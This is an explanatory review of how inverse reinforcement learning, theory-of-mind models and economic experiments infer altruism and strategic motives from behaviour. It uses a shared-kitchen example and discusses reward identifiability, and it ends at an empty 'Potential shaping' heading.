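# Inferring Social Preferences from Behaviour: What Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Theory-of-Mind Models Recover and Misattribute

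## What does it mean to infer an agent's rewards and its concern for others?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, on the assumption that it pursues them with reasonable competence. Computer scientists developed the method to avoid writing down a machine's goals by hand. Economists use a closely related method, and some psychologists use IRL as a model of how people understand one another. The inference gets harder when several agents interact, because an agent may also want another agent to benefit or be harmed.

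Suppose two cooks, Ada and Ben, share a kitchen, and Ada keeps passing Ben ingredients. She may like Ben and want his evening to go well, or she may not care about him but enjoy seeing dishes go out, which happens faster when he has what he needs. She may expect him to wash her pans later, or she may just be clearing her counter. The passing looks the same in every case. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a similar simulated kitchen, where three chefs work two to a shift and can pass ingredients or block the cooking pot. They warn that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. *MA-UITD* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from social behaviour, makes a similar point about animals, whose choices depend on both their own preferences and what they expect others to do, so similar actions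 can have different incentives behind them.

### The kitchen as a Markov game

To say anything precise about Ada, the observer needs a model of the kitchen. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, including where each cook stands, what each is holding, and what is in the pot. In each state, each cook picks an action, and the two actions together determine the next state, perhaps with some element of chance. A model like this, with several agents acting at once, is called a *Markov game*. Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen has 3,420 states and five actions, four for moving and one for interacting with whatever is in front of the cook.

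A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises the total over time. One of the simulated chefs gets 1 for each delivery, another gets 1 for cooking, and the third gets rewards for both. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 1 that happens ten steps after a chef passes the onion is worth about 0.35 at the moment of passing. The *value* of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation.

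Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) quotes an early statement of the task by Stuart Russell. In it, an observer must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, along with its sensory inputs and a model of its environment where these are needed or available. Multi-agent IRL infers the reward functions of several interacting agents.

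An observer could learn to copy Ada's habits without assuming that she has any purpose, which is called *imitation learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, explains that assuming a purpose makes it possible to predict behaviour in situations with no close precedent. Its example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation. Economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, and then computed how the same people would buy and trade cars under lower taxes. Similarly, Ada's reward function might help an observer predict what she would do with a stranger at Ben's station, which her habits give no basis for predicting.

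### Noisy choice and equilibrium

Nobody picks the best action every time, and a model that insisted on it would collapse at Ada's first slip. Most of the work in this field therefore uses a softer rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its value):

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent.

The number β is the agent's *choice precision*. Suppose that passing the onion is worth 1 more to Ada than keeping it. With β = 0 she chooses at random and passes it half the time. With β = 1 she passes it 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a cook with a weak preference who chooses precisely can behave just like one with a strong preference who chooses carelessly.

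The noise can be interpreted in two ways, although the formula is the same under both. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat the noise parameter as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent makes no mistakes, and her choices look random because the observer sees only part of what she sees. When Ada holds back an onion, she may have slipped under the first interpretation, but under the second she had a reason the observer couldn't see, such as noticing that the onion was rotten.

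With two cooks, the value of Ada's action also depends on what Ben will do. If he leaves every onion on the counter, passing them achieves nothing. Game theorists handle this dependence with the concept of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) is the noisy version, in which each agent follows the rule above with precision β and computes its values from the others' actual policies. As β grows without limit, a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. A given set of rewards has a unique QRE if choices are noisy enough, but not in general, although Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as unique. For example, if the cooks only need to agree on which side of the counter to pass each other, and both choose precisely, then "both keep left" and "both keep right" are each a QRE, so the same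 rewards can produce two different patterns of behaviour.

### What goes into a single act

Several distinct quantities can explain why Ada passes an onion. Her *intrinsic reward*, r, is what she gains from her own outcomes, apart from any concern for Ben. A *social preference* is concern, positive or negative, for Ben's outcomes for their own sake. Her *altruism level*, λ, measures that concern as the weight she puts on his intrinsic reward relative to her own. At λ = 0 she ignores his welfare, at λ = 1 she counts it equally with hers, and at λ = −1 she cares as much about harming him as about her own good.

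A *strategic incentive* is a reason to act that comes from how others will respond, such as a return favour or a better reputation. Ada's hope that Ben will wash her pans affects her choice through Q, because passing him the onion now changes what he does later. This hope is not part of her concern for him and needs no separate term in her reward function. An observer who leaves Ben's responses out of the model must explain the passing some other way, and may attribute it to Ada liking Ben.

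Ada's choices also depend on what she believes Ben wants, knows and is about to do. Villin and Dimitrakakis set these beliefs aside by assuming that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other.

Some invented numbers show how badly these quantities can run together. Let each onion be worth 4 to Ben, and let Ada know it.

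| Ada's motive | Direct gain or cost to Ada | λ | Return favour she expects | β | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the work | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Cares about Ben | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Wants a favour back | −1 | 0 | +2 | 1 | 73% |
| Loves the work, mildly dislikes Ben | +2 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Loves the work, chooses carelessly | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 73% |

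An observer could watch this one situation for years and never tell the rows apart, but the cooks would behave differently if Ben stopped needing onions and Ada knew it. The cook who cares about him would then pass only 27% of the time, while the cook who likes the work would still pass 73% of the time and the one who mildly dislikes him would rise to 88%. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions, so λ is not identifiable from this situation alone. Reward functions also have some built-in ambiguity because of *potential shaping*, which changes a reward function without changing optimal behaviour.

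Here, "intrinsic reward" means the self-regarding part of what drives an agent, whatever it consists of, so a cook who works only for the wages has an intrinsic reward. Elsewhere, "intrinsic motivation" often means curiosity, or enjoyment of an activity for its own sake. Some papers reverse the terms. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) uses "extrinsic" for the payoff from the game and "intrinsic" for the social preference added to it.

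### Theory of mind as IRL with beliefs added

A *theory-of-mind model* explains an agent's acts by its goals and beliefs, including its beliefs about other agents. Psychologists call the everyday human capacity to do this "theory of mind". *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) reviews the idea that IRL formally describes this capacity. In the paper's example, a friend doesn't turn up for coffee. She may have lost track of time. But if we then learn that the coffee shop has another branch next to her office, a better explanation is that she is sitting there, wondering where everyone is.

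Inferring someone's beliefs and desires from their actions is similar to IRL. In a reinforcement learning model, the agent's picture of the world and its reward function together produce a policy, much as beliefs and desires in everyday psychology together produce an intention, which produces an act. The observer uses Bayesian inference to work backwards from the act. They propose several combinations of belief and desire, work out what each would lead the agent to do, and weight each by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it predicts what the agent did. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that jointly infers beliefs, desires and perceptions using only how someone moves through a small space.

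Ruiz-Serra and Harré match rewards to desires, the agent's own model of its surroundings to beliefs, and the policy to intentions. Jara-Ettinger is more guarded and notes that researchers agree little on the mapping, having interpreted the reward function as a goal, a desire, or an intention specific to one context.

Modelling an agent's beliefs can change what an observer infers about her rewards. Suppose Ada hands Ben onions while he is making a dessert. A method that assumes she knows what he is making has to explain this through her rewards, and may infer that she is hostile to him. A method that also models her beliefs can explain it more simply by inferring that she thinks he is making soup. But it has more combinations of beliefs and rewards to choose from, so it can avoid a bad explanation and still be left with several good ones.

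Beliefs about other minds can also nest. Ada may treat Ben's habits as fixed, expect him to act on his own goals, or expect him to be working out hers. In the last case, she may pass the onion partly to influence what he thinks of her. *Depth of reasoning* is the number of steps of "what I think you think" that an agent carries out. A theory-of-mind model allows either cook to be wrong about the other's policy, whereas a QRE rules this out because each agent responds to the others' actual policies.

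*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way. In the study, 43 people watched agents choose between slot machines that paid out in food. The participants knew each agent's tastes, which were similar to their own for one agent and dissimilar for the other, but never saw what the machines paid. They then played the machines themselves. A model that inferred the payouts from the agents' choices described nearly all the participants better than a model of copying, even one that could reverse what it copied from the dissimilar agent. This is decent evidence that people can use a model of choice to infer what led to the choices they see. It doesn't show that they can infer a motive, because the participants were told the preferences and had to infer the outcomes, whereas Ada's observer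 has roughly the opposite problem of knowing the outcomes and having to infer the preferences.

Jara-Ettinger raises two doubts that bear on that problem. The first is that a reward function does not show where the rewards come from. Someone who walks to a café may want the coffee or the company, and the walk alone isn't enough to show how many such sources there are, so the observer has to make assumptions about the kinds of thing people usually want. The second is that IRL typically assumes everyone chooses in the same way, whereas real people forget, get impatient and overlook solutions that seem obvious afterwards. A mismatch between the assumed model of the agent and how the agent really decides is called *misspecification*, and it can make a lapse of memory look like a lack of concern.

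### Why a good prediction is not enough

Any row of the table would be enough to predict the next onion, but the choice of row matters when somebody acts on the inferred motive. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist crisps and has been buying small bags to limit how many they eat. The pantry correctly predicts that the crisps will disappear, so it orders large bags, and then more of them, which leaves the owner worse off. More data of the same kind would not help, because better predictions of what the owner eats don't by themselves show what the owner wants.

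Besides the fictional pantry, Kleinberg and colleagues discuss an audit of Facebook. Its feed algorithm, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users and posts by White friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern held after the auditors controlled for interest in the content, yet when asked directly, users seemed to value the two groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the gap to automatic, unreflective clicking. They note that Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same bias. Stated preferences are also a form of behaviour and can mislead too. But *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, concludes that ranking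 by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement.

The same mistake can occur when inferring social motives. In one of their tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred rewards from chefs who were all indifferent or slightly hostile to one another, then built an artificial kitchen partner whose level of altruism they could set. When they used the rewards recovered by an existing multi-agent method, raising the partner's intended altruism did not make its human-role teammate better off, and sometimes left it worse off. This happened because a more altruistic partner put more weight on a faulty estimate of what the teammate enjoyed. All the chefs were simulated and chose by the noisy rule given above, so temptation, fatigue and other human quirks played no part in the error.

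## When is cooperation a sign of concern for others?

Ada's help is evidence that she cares about Ben only if the observer knows what else she expects to gain by it. Suppose that helping costs her 1 and gives him 3, and that she chooses with precision β = 1. Let G be the future gain she expects from his response, such as clean pans at the end of the shift. The log-odds of helping are the natural logarithm of the chance that she helps divided by the chance that she doesn't, and the noisy choice rule makes them equal to the difference in value between the two actions:

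log-odds of helping = 3λ − 1 + G

If Ada helps 73% of the time, her log-odds of helping are 1, so 3λ + G = 2. This is one equation with two unknowns, so cooks with very different values of λ and G could help equally often.

| Cook | λ | G | Helps while the shifts continue | Helps in an anonymous last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2/3 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Selfish strategist | 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
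| Hostile strategist | −1/3 | 3 | 73% | 12% |

More shifts of the same kind wouldn't tell these cooks apart, but an anonymous last round would, because Ben couldn't return the favour and nobody Ada met later would know what she did. G would then be 0, so we could infer λ directly from the helping rate. A rate of 27% would imply λ = 0, and a rate of 73% would imply λ = 2/3.

Each relationship has only one last round. If Ada helps in it, the odds that she is the altruist rather than the selfish strategist rise by a factor of only 2.7 (73/27). Pooling many people gives more data but creates a new ambiguity. If 27% of a crowd help in their last round, everyone may be selfish and sometimes help by mistake, or about a quarter may be altruists who always help while the rest never do. Economists have therefore tried to observe the same person both when more rounds will follow and when none will.

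### Taking the future away

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare what the same person would do, at the same moment, if the game were ending and if it were continuing. In each period, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One player moved first and the other responded, and after each period the game continued with probability 0.6. Nobody knew whether the current period was the last, so each player submitted one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. The second mover also chose separately for a partner who cooperated and a partner who defected.

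Thirty pairs played this version. The second movers' most common strategy, at 44%, was to defect regardless. Another 33% of the time, they returned cooperation while the game continued but defected in the last period, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. They returned cooperation to the end only 6% of the time, and cooperated no matter what about 5% of the time. Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative actions. Behaviour didn't differ significantly in two control groups that made their choices in a more ordinary way, although the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

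Reuben and Suetens conclude that the reputation builders cooperated solely for strategic reasons. The payoffs suggest that "solely" is too strong, because defecting in the last period rules out very strong concern for the partner but not moderate concern. After the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate too, which gives each player 22 points, or defect, which gives her 33 and her partner 10. Cooperating therefore gives her 11 fewer points and her partner 12 more, so a precise chooser who weighs her partner's points by λ would cooperate in the last period only if λ were above 11/12, or about 0.92. The altruist in the table, with λ = 2/3, would defect. She could still have cooperated earlier out of both concern and strategy, and Reuben and Suetens would then have classed her with the purely selfish.

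With the same payoffs, if the first mover has defected, the second mover gives up only 5 points by cooperating and her partner gains 18, so a λ of 0.28 would be enough for her to cooperate. Someone who puts a constant weight on her partner's payoff should therefore be kinder to defectors than to cooperators. The second movers did the reverse, cooperating in the last period with 21% of cooperators and 6% of defectors. These figures are only suggestive, because Reuben and Suetens report a significant gap only for the earlier periods, when the rates were 48% and 12% and second movers also had future periods to consider. Still, the last-period figures fit a single λ less well than they fit a concern that depends on how the partner has behaved, or a dislike of ending up worse off than the partner.

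First movers are harder to interpret because they had to guess what their partners would do. They cooperated 56% of the time when the game was going to continue and 19% in the last period. A first mover who would cooperate with a cooperator may still defect if she expects the other player to defect, so her choice reflects her expectations as well as her concern for the other player. Across both roles, cooperation fell by 32.9 percentage points in the last period. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 of those points to first movers who anticipated defection, 13.6 to second movers who no longer had future periods to consider, and less than one to second movers reacting to defection. An observer who attributed the whole drop to strategic motives would mistake some of the first movers' pessimism about their partners for selfishness.

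Strategic cooperation also depends on what people believe about others' motives. The experimenters set the chance of continuation at 0.60, just below the 0.61 at which players known to be selfish could sustain cooperation. A selfish second mover could still gain by building a reputation if she thought that some first movers would reciprocate to the end. Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, such first movers would need to make up only 2.8% of the total. A few people with real concern for others, or even the belief that such people exist, can thus lead selfish people to cooperate a good deal.

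Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, removed the prospect of further play in a different game. In each period, a computer drew a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, and the two payoffs never summed to less than zero. Both players saw both payoffs and decided whether to approve them. If either refused, both got nothing. Approving a loss for oneself was therefore a favour to the other player. The participants were 132 New York University undergraduates, who each played ten of these games. Each game lasted at least six periods and then continued with probability 0.8 after each one. Some participants learned when they had reached the last period.

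Participants who knew that a period was the last, and who would get a new partner for the next game, accepted 11.2% of loss-making offers in that period, down from 19.4% in earlier periods. Participants who kept the same partner for all ten games also knew when a period was the last of its game, but their acceptance rate didn't fall. It was 22.5% in earlier periods and 24.1% in the last. A final period therefore removes G only if the relationship ends with it.

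Cabral and colleagues could also look for concern while players still had future rounds to consider, by varying the partner's gain separately from the player's own loss. Suppose Ada would lose 20 by approving an offer. With λ = 0.5 and no thought for the future, she should approve if Ben gains more than 40 and refuse if he gains less. A selfish player who is building goodwill should accept any loss up to some limit, whatever the partner gains. In the selfish equilibrium that Cabral and colleagues calculated, that limit was 27. Participants with a fixed partner accepted losses up to about 19 on average, and those with changing partners up to about 10 to 13.

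Each participant saw about a hundred offers, enough to estimate a separate choice rule for each. For 98 of the 132, only their own payoff had a detectable effect on whether they accepted, and for another 26 the partner's payoff mattered too. The remaining eight didn't fit either description. Cabral and colleagues therefore call about 74% of their participants strictly selfish. That is probably too high, since a weak concern for the partner could easily go undetected in a hundred choices. Some selfish players may also have been misclassified. If partners repay big favours more generously than small ones, a selfish player has a reason to care how much her partner gains, and she will look altruistic.

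The experiment found little sign that people were directly repaying past kindness. A partner's record of accepting losses had a significant effect in only 5 of 121 individual analyses, when chance alone would produce about six. But among participants who kept the same partner, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five, a modest correlation of about 0.29 in magnitude. In the published version, Cabral and colleagues (2014) still favour a selfish, forward-looking explanation but add that past kindness affects behaviour in a subtler way.

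An experimenter can also hide future rounds from participants instead of removing them. In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) used a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. Every pair played twice, but in one treatment the second meeting came as a surprise, so nobody could have returned money in the first meeting in order to gain in the second. Johnsen and Kvaløy found that participants anticipated strategic reciprocity in others. A sender who expects her partner to protect his reputation can trust him without thinking him kind or being kind herself. Surprise sets G to zero cleanly, but it is hard to repeat with the same people.

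### Does generosity in one game predict cooperation in another?

If concern for others drives cooperation in repeated games, then people who give money away when they have nothing to gain should also cooperate more. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2013) tested this with 278 participants, mostly undergraduates around Boston. Participants first played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and one time in eight the computer reversed a player's intended move. Each participant then played a *dictator game*, dividing $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part later and had no say in the division. On average they gave $1.07, and 55% gave nothing.

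When the partner gained only 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium for selfish players. In that group, people who gave something in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more in the repeated game. When the partner gained more, selfish players could sustain cooperation, and the estimated difference was only 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those groups, people who gave nothing were slightly less likely to always defect, although the evidence for this is weak. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise their long-term earnings.

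A missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because strategic incentives can hide concern for others without replacing it. In the kitchen example with G = 0, the selfish cook helps 27% of the time and the altruist with λ = 2/3 helps 73% of the time, a gap of 46 points. If both have a future worth G = 2, the selfish cook helps 73% of the time and the altruist 95%, so the gap shrinks to 22 points even though the altruist cares just as much as before. With G = 4 the rates are 95% and 99%, and an experiment would need a great many observations to tell the two cooks apart.

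In the groups where cooperation could pay, participants opened with cooperation 75% to 79% of the time, so altruists could still have cooperated more often than others. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect half as large as the one in the group where cooperation couldn't pay, which is about what the kitchen example would predict. That group had only three sessions, and it differed significantly from the others only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. Their result is good evidence that altruism doesn't explain most of the variation in who cooperates when cooperation pays, but much weaker evidence that altruism is absent.

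Two further findings support their conclusion. When participants rated their reasons for cooperating after the games, a large majority put earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, avoiding upsetting them or doing the morally right thing. Dreber and colleagues also calculated how well each strategy would serve a player with social preferences. Simple altruism could account for cooperation where the returns were low, but it predicted too much cooperation where they were high. *Inequity aversion*, a dislike of having either more or less than one's partner, explained the cooperation no better. Where the returns were low, the best strategy for an inequity-averse player was to defect every time, as it was for a selfish one.

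All of this assumes that dictator giving measures concern for others. Dreber and colleagues note that it correlates with charitable giving and with returning money that arrives in a misaddressed envelope, sometimes years later, but that the amounts people give also depend on how private the decision is and what other options are available. A separate problem is that a person's preferences may change from one game to another, so a zero correlation could come from instability as well as from selfishness.

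### What can remain when the future is gone

A person has no strategic reason to help in the last round of a game, but may still help for reasons other than concern. Ada might enjoy seeing herself as a helpful cook, whether or not her help benefits Ben. If that feeling is worth 2 to her, her log-odds of helping in the last round are 3λ − 1 + 2, so she helps 73% of the time even if λ = 0. An observer who leaves this enjoyment out of her intrinsic reward will infer from that rate that λ = 2/3.

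In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish several of these motives. In his model, an altruist adds a fraction of her partner's earnings to her own, a dutiful player gets a fixed bonus from cooperating, and an efficiency-seeker gets a fixed bonus only when both players cooperate. All three types, as well as selfish players, may also cooperate strategically. Pairs played for five periods, and in some sessions each period's payoffs were a quarter of the previous period's. By the fifth period in those sessions, a player who defected on a cooperator gained less than one Canadian cent.

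Shrinking the payoffs affects these motives differently. The altruist's cost of helping falls in proportion to the good she does her partner, so the balance between the two stays the same. A fixed bonus doesn't shrink, so even a small one will eventually outweigh the money. Faster-declining payoffs should therefore increase cooperation in the last period if people are dutiful or seeking efficiency, but not if they are altruists. Cooperation did rise, and players also responded to their partner's most recent move, which a fixed bonus for one's own cooperation can't explain. Chakraborty estimates that 40–49% of the participants were selfish, 36–45% were efficiency-seekers, 6–20% were altruists and 1–4% were dutiful.

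By these estimates, most people who cooperated for non-strategic reasons were motivated by something other than concern for their partner's earnings. It is less clear whether efficiency-seekers count as caring about others. Someone might enjoy mutual cooperation because it is good for both players, because it is fair, or because she likes it when a plan works, and Chakraborty's model represents all three as the same bonus. The percentages also depend on his list of four motives, because the model would have to classify any other motive as one of those four or treat it as noise.

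People can care what others think of them even when those opinions can't affect their later earnings. Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, argue that the main theories of reciprocity overlook external motives such as social pressure and social image. Researchers often compare how much people share with a stranger and with someone who has just been generous to them. People may share more with the generous person because they feel warmer towards them, or because the earlier gift made it more awkward to refuse. To study this, Malmendier and colleagues compared giving in an ordinary dictator game with giving in a "double dictator" game, where the second player decides after the first has been kind or unkind.

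The equation should therefore include social pressure alongside G. A last round removes that pressure only if Ada's choice is private. Hiding her identity from Ben may not be enough if she thinks the experimenter is judging her. Embarrassment and concern can both lead her to help a stranger she will never meet again, but a cook who helps out of embarrassment would be relieved if nobody had asked her.

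### Kindness or confusion?

Some apparent kindness may be a mistake. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma or a dictator game, a selfish person should never give anything away, so any error makes her look more generous. In the kitchen, suppose that Ada doesn't understand the last round and chooses at random. She helps half the time, so her log-odds of helping are 0. An observer who assumes β = 1 will solve 3λ − 1 = 0 and infer an altruism level of λ = 1/3, even though Ada's random choices are no evidence of altruism.

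Misjudging the future can distort the observer's inference more. If Ada knows that a favour costs her 1 but acts as though Ben could repay it with a favour worth 2, she will help 73% of the time in the last round, and the observer will take her for the altruist. Cabral and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier experiments. People in everyday life often meet again, and participants may bring strategies that work there into a laboratory game where they don't. Such a participant is selfish, and her choices would be consistent if the game were the one she imagines.

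One way to test for confusion is to replace Ben with a computer program that earns nothing. This removes the term 3λ from the log-odds, so concern for the partner can't explain any help that remains. If people helped a computer in the last round as often as they help a person, there would be no reason to attribute the help given to a person to concern. Help given to the computer could come from habit or from enjoying cooperation rather than from confusion, so the test would give an upper limit on confusion.

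Researchers have also used computers to test whether people cooperate strategically. Chakraborty describes a 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which people had a varying chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, copying its opponent's previous move. People cooperated more when they were more likely to face the computer. Concern for a human partner should have made them cooperate less, since they were less likely to have one. But cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is profitable, so these participants were behaving sensibly, and the result doesn't show how many people are confused.

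Several findings count against confusion as a general explanation. Reuben and Suetens had participants answer questions about the rules before playing, and from the first period participants cooperated much less in their choices for a last period than in their other choices. This gap would not have appeared unless most participants understood that the last period was different. The strategies were also fairly stable. Of the second movers who were unwilling to cooperate in a last period, 89% were still unwilling in the next one, while 75% of those who were willing remained so. This stability rules out random choice, although some participants could have misunderstood the game in the same way each time.

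Confusion is a more plausible alternative explanation for the small amount of apparent kindness that remains when there are no future rounds. For example, Chakraborty found that last-period cooperation rose when payoffs dwindled. With less than a cent at stake, the noisy choice rule predicts that even selfish people will choose almost at random, which would raise cooperation without any sense of duty or preference for efficiency. Chakraborty's model allows for this by estimating how sensitive players are to differences in payoff. More persuasively, in the sessions with the fastest decline, about a third of participants responded strongly to whether their partner had just cooperated and about another third defected almost every time, so neither group was choosing at random. He also argues that a failure to look far enough ahead can't explain cooperation in the last period, because no later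 periods remain.

Reuben and Suetens's data allow a similar check. In the last period, second movers cooperated 21% of the time when their partner had cooperated and 6% of the time when their partner had defected. If the 6% were all errors, and errors were equally common after cooperation, up to 15 of the 21 percentage points would remain for other motives. This estimate is rough, because a real altruist might also help a defector, and because only thirty people played as second movers. Still, it suggests that confusion could explain a noticeable share of last-round cooperation, but not all of it.

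### Why an observer needs to know what people expect

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse, so comparing offers in the two games should show how much of a generous offer comes from fear of rejection. But the comparison alone can't show what motivated a particular proposer, because that depends on how likely she thought a refusal was.

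Suppose Ada can offer Ben either 5 or 2 out of 10, and is certain he would accept 5. If she thinks there is a 40% chance he would accept 2, that offer is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to her on average, so she offers 5 even if she is selfish. She would offer 5 even if she disliked Ben, as long as λ, the weight she puts on his payoff, were above −0.43. If she instead thinks there is a 90% chance he would accept 2, the low offer is worth 7.2 to her on average, and she would offer 5 only if λ were above 0.69. An observer who assumes Ada believes the chance is 90% when she believes it is 40% will therefore mistake an indifferent or even hostile proposer for a strong altruist. Seeing more fair offers would not correct the mistake, because both explanations predict a fair offer every time.

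Economists have often dealt with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that players' beliefs match how often others really accept or refuse. A quantal response equilibrium includes the same assumption. If Ada misjudges Ben, a model with this assumption must attribute the effects of her error to something else, which may be concern for him or careless choice.

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, asked proposers in an ultimatum game how they expected others to respond to different offers, instead of assuming their expectations. About half the proposers answered questions about acceptance and the rest about rejection. The researchers drew a large sample from the Dutch population and gave each person one role. According to their supplement, 377 people made offers in the ultimatum game,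 335 responded to offers and 260 were dictators. Since nobody was both a proposer and a dictator, the researchers couldn't subtract one offer from the other for each person. They fitted a single model of choice to both games, using the proposers' own estimates of how likely different offers were to be accepted.

Bellemare and colleagues predicted choices much better with these stated beliefs than by assuming rational expectations, even for choices they hadn't used to fit the model. An earlier version of the work, *Actions and Beliefs* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2005), also reports that the model had less noise when it used stated beliefs. Some behaviour that had looked erratic was apparently a reasonable response to mistaken expectations. In reward inference, a wrong assumption about beliefs can therefore distort the estimate of β as well as the estimate of λ.

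In the Dutch sample, Bellemare and colleagues also found that young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality than others. Most participants in the experiments by Cabral, Dreber and Chakraborty were undergraduates, so concern for others may play a larger role in the wider population than the small one found in those experiments.

Beliefs matter even for the player who moves last. A responder who refuses a low offer in a single ultimatum game has no later rounds to consider and already knows what the proposer has done. He may refuse because he dislikes the unequal division, or because he thinks the proposer meant to treat him badly. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007), in *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, asked responders how likely they thought each possible offer was, and used the answers in a model that separates the two motives. An offer of 3 may seem insulting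 to someone who expected 5 and generous to someone who expected 1. The relative importance of the two motives varied with the responders' social and economic background.

Expectations can also make people look forgiving. In Dreber and colleagues' noisy game, participants who tended to blame an unprovoked defection on the computer's random reversals cooperated more. Participants' generosity in the dictator game didn't predict this tendency. An observer who saw only the cooperation might mistake a difference in what these players believed had happened for unusual kindness.

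When asked about their beliefs, people may give answers that fit the choices they made. A proposer who offers half out of kindness may later persuade herself that a lower offer would have been rejected, and one who offers little may say she was sure the responder would accept. Better predictions don't rule this out, because a belief adjusted to fit a choice will predict that choice very well. The dictator decisions offer some protection because the recipient can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't affect them.

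## How much would unlimited observations reveal about a reward function?

The experiments with people gave researchers about a hundred choices per person at most, so some of the uncertainty came from a shortage of data. An observer with unlimited data could watch Ada in every situation the kitchen can produce until they knew her policy exactly. For now, we treat Ben as part of the kitchen, with fixed habits that Ada knows, so that there is only one agent to explain. The observer would still have to infer Ada's reward function from her policy, and many reward functions lead to the same policy.

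If Ada always picks a best action, a reward of 0 for everything explains whatever she does, because every action ties for best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a constant reward like this to show why the problem has no unique answer. A reward of 1 for whatever Ada does in each state, and 0 for anything else, would fit just as well.

Noisy choice at least excludes the zero reward, since a cook with nothing to gain would choose at random. If Ada passes the onion 73% of the time and β = 1, passing must be worth 1 more to her than keeping it. But that difference is a difference in Q, which combines what she gains now with everything she expects to gain later. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy can't separate the two. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce Ada's policy while making v(s) the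 total she can expect from that state onwards:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. (In their version of the noisy rule, the agent values some variety in its choices, and v includes the value of that variety.) Since the observer can choose v freely, one number per state remains undetermined. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen, with 3,420 states and five actions, a chef's reward function has 17,100 numbers. The policy has four independent probabilities per state, or 13,680 in all, which leaves 3,420 numbers undetermined however long the observer watches.

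Setting v to 0 everywhere gives a reward of (1/β) log π(a | s), so Ada's reward for an action depends only on how often she takes it in that state. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and note that it fits behaviour perfectly. Under this reward function, Ada never needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward for each action is enough to explain how often she takes it. If she really passes onions so that Ben will wash her pans, the function represents that strategic incentive as a taste for passing onions.

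### Potential shaping

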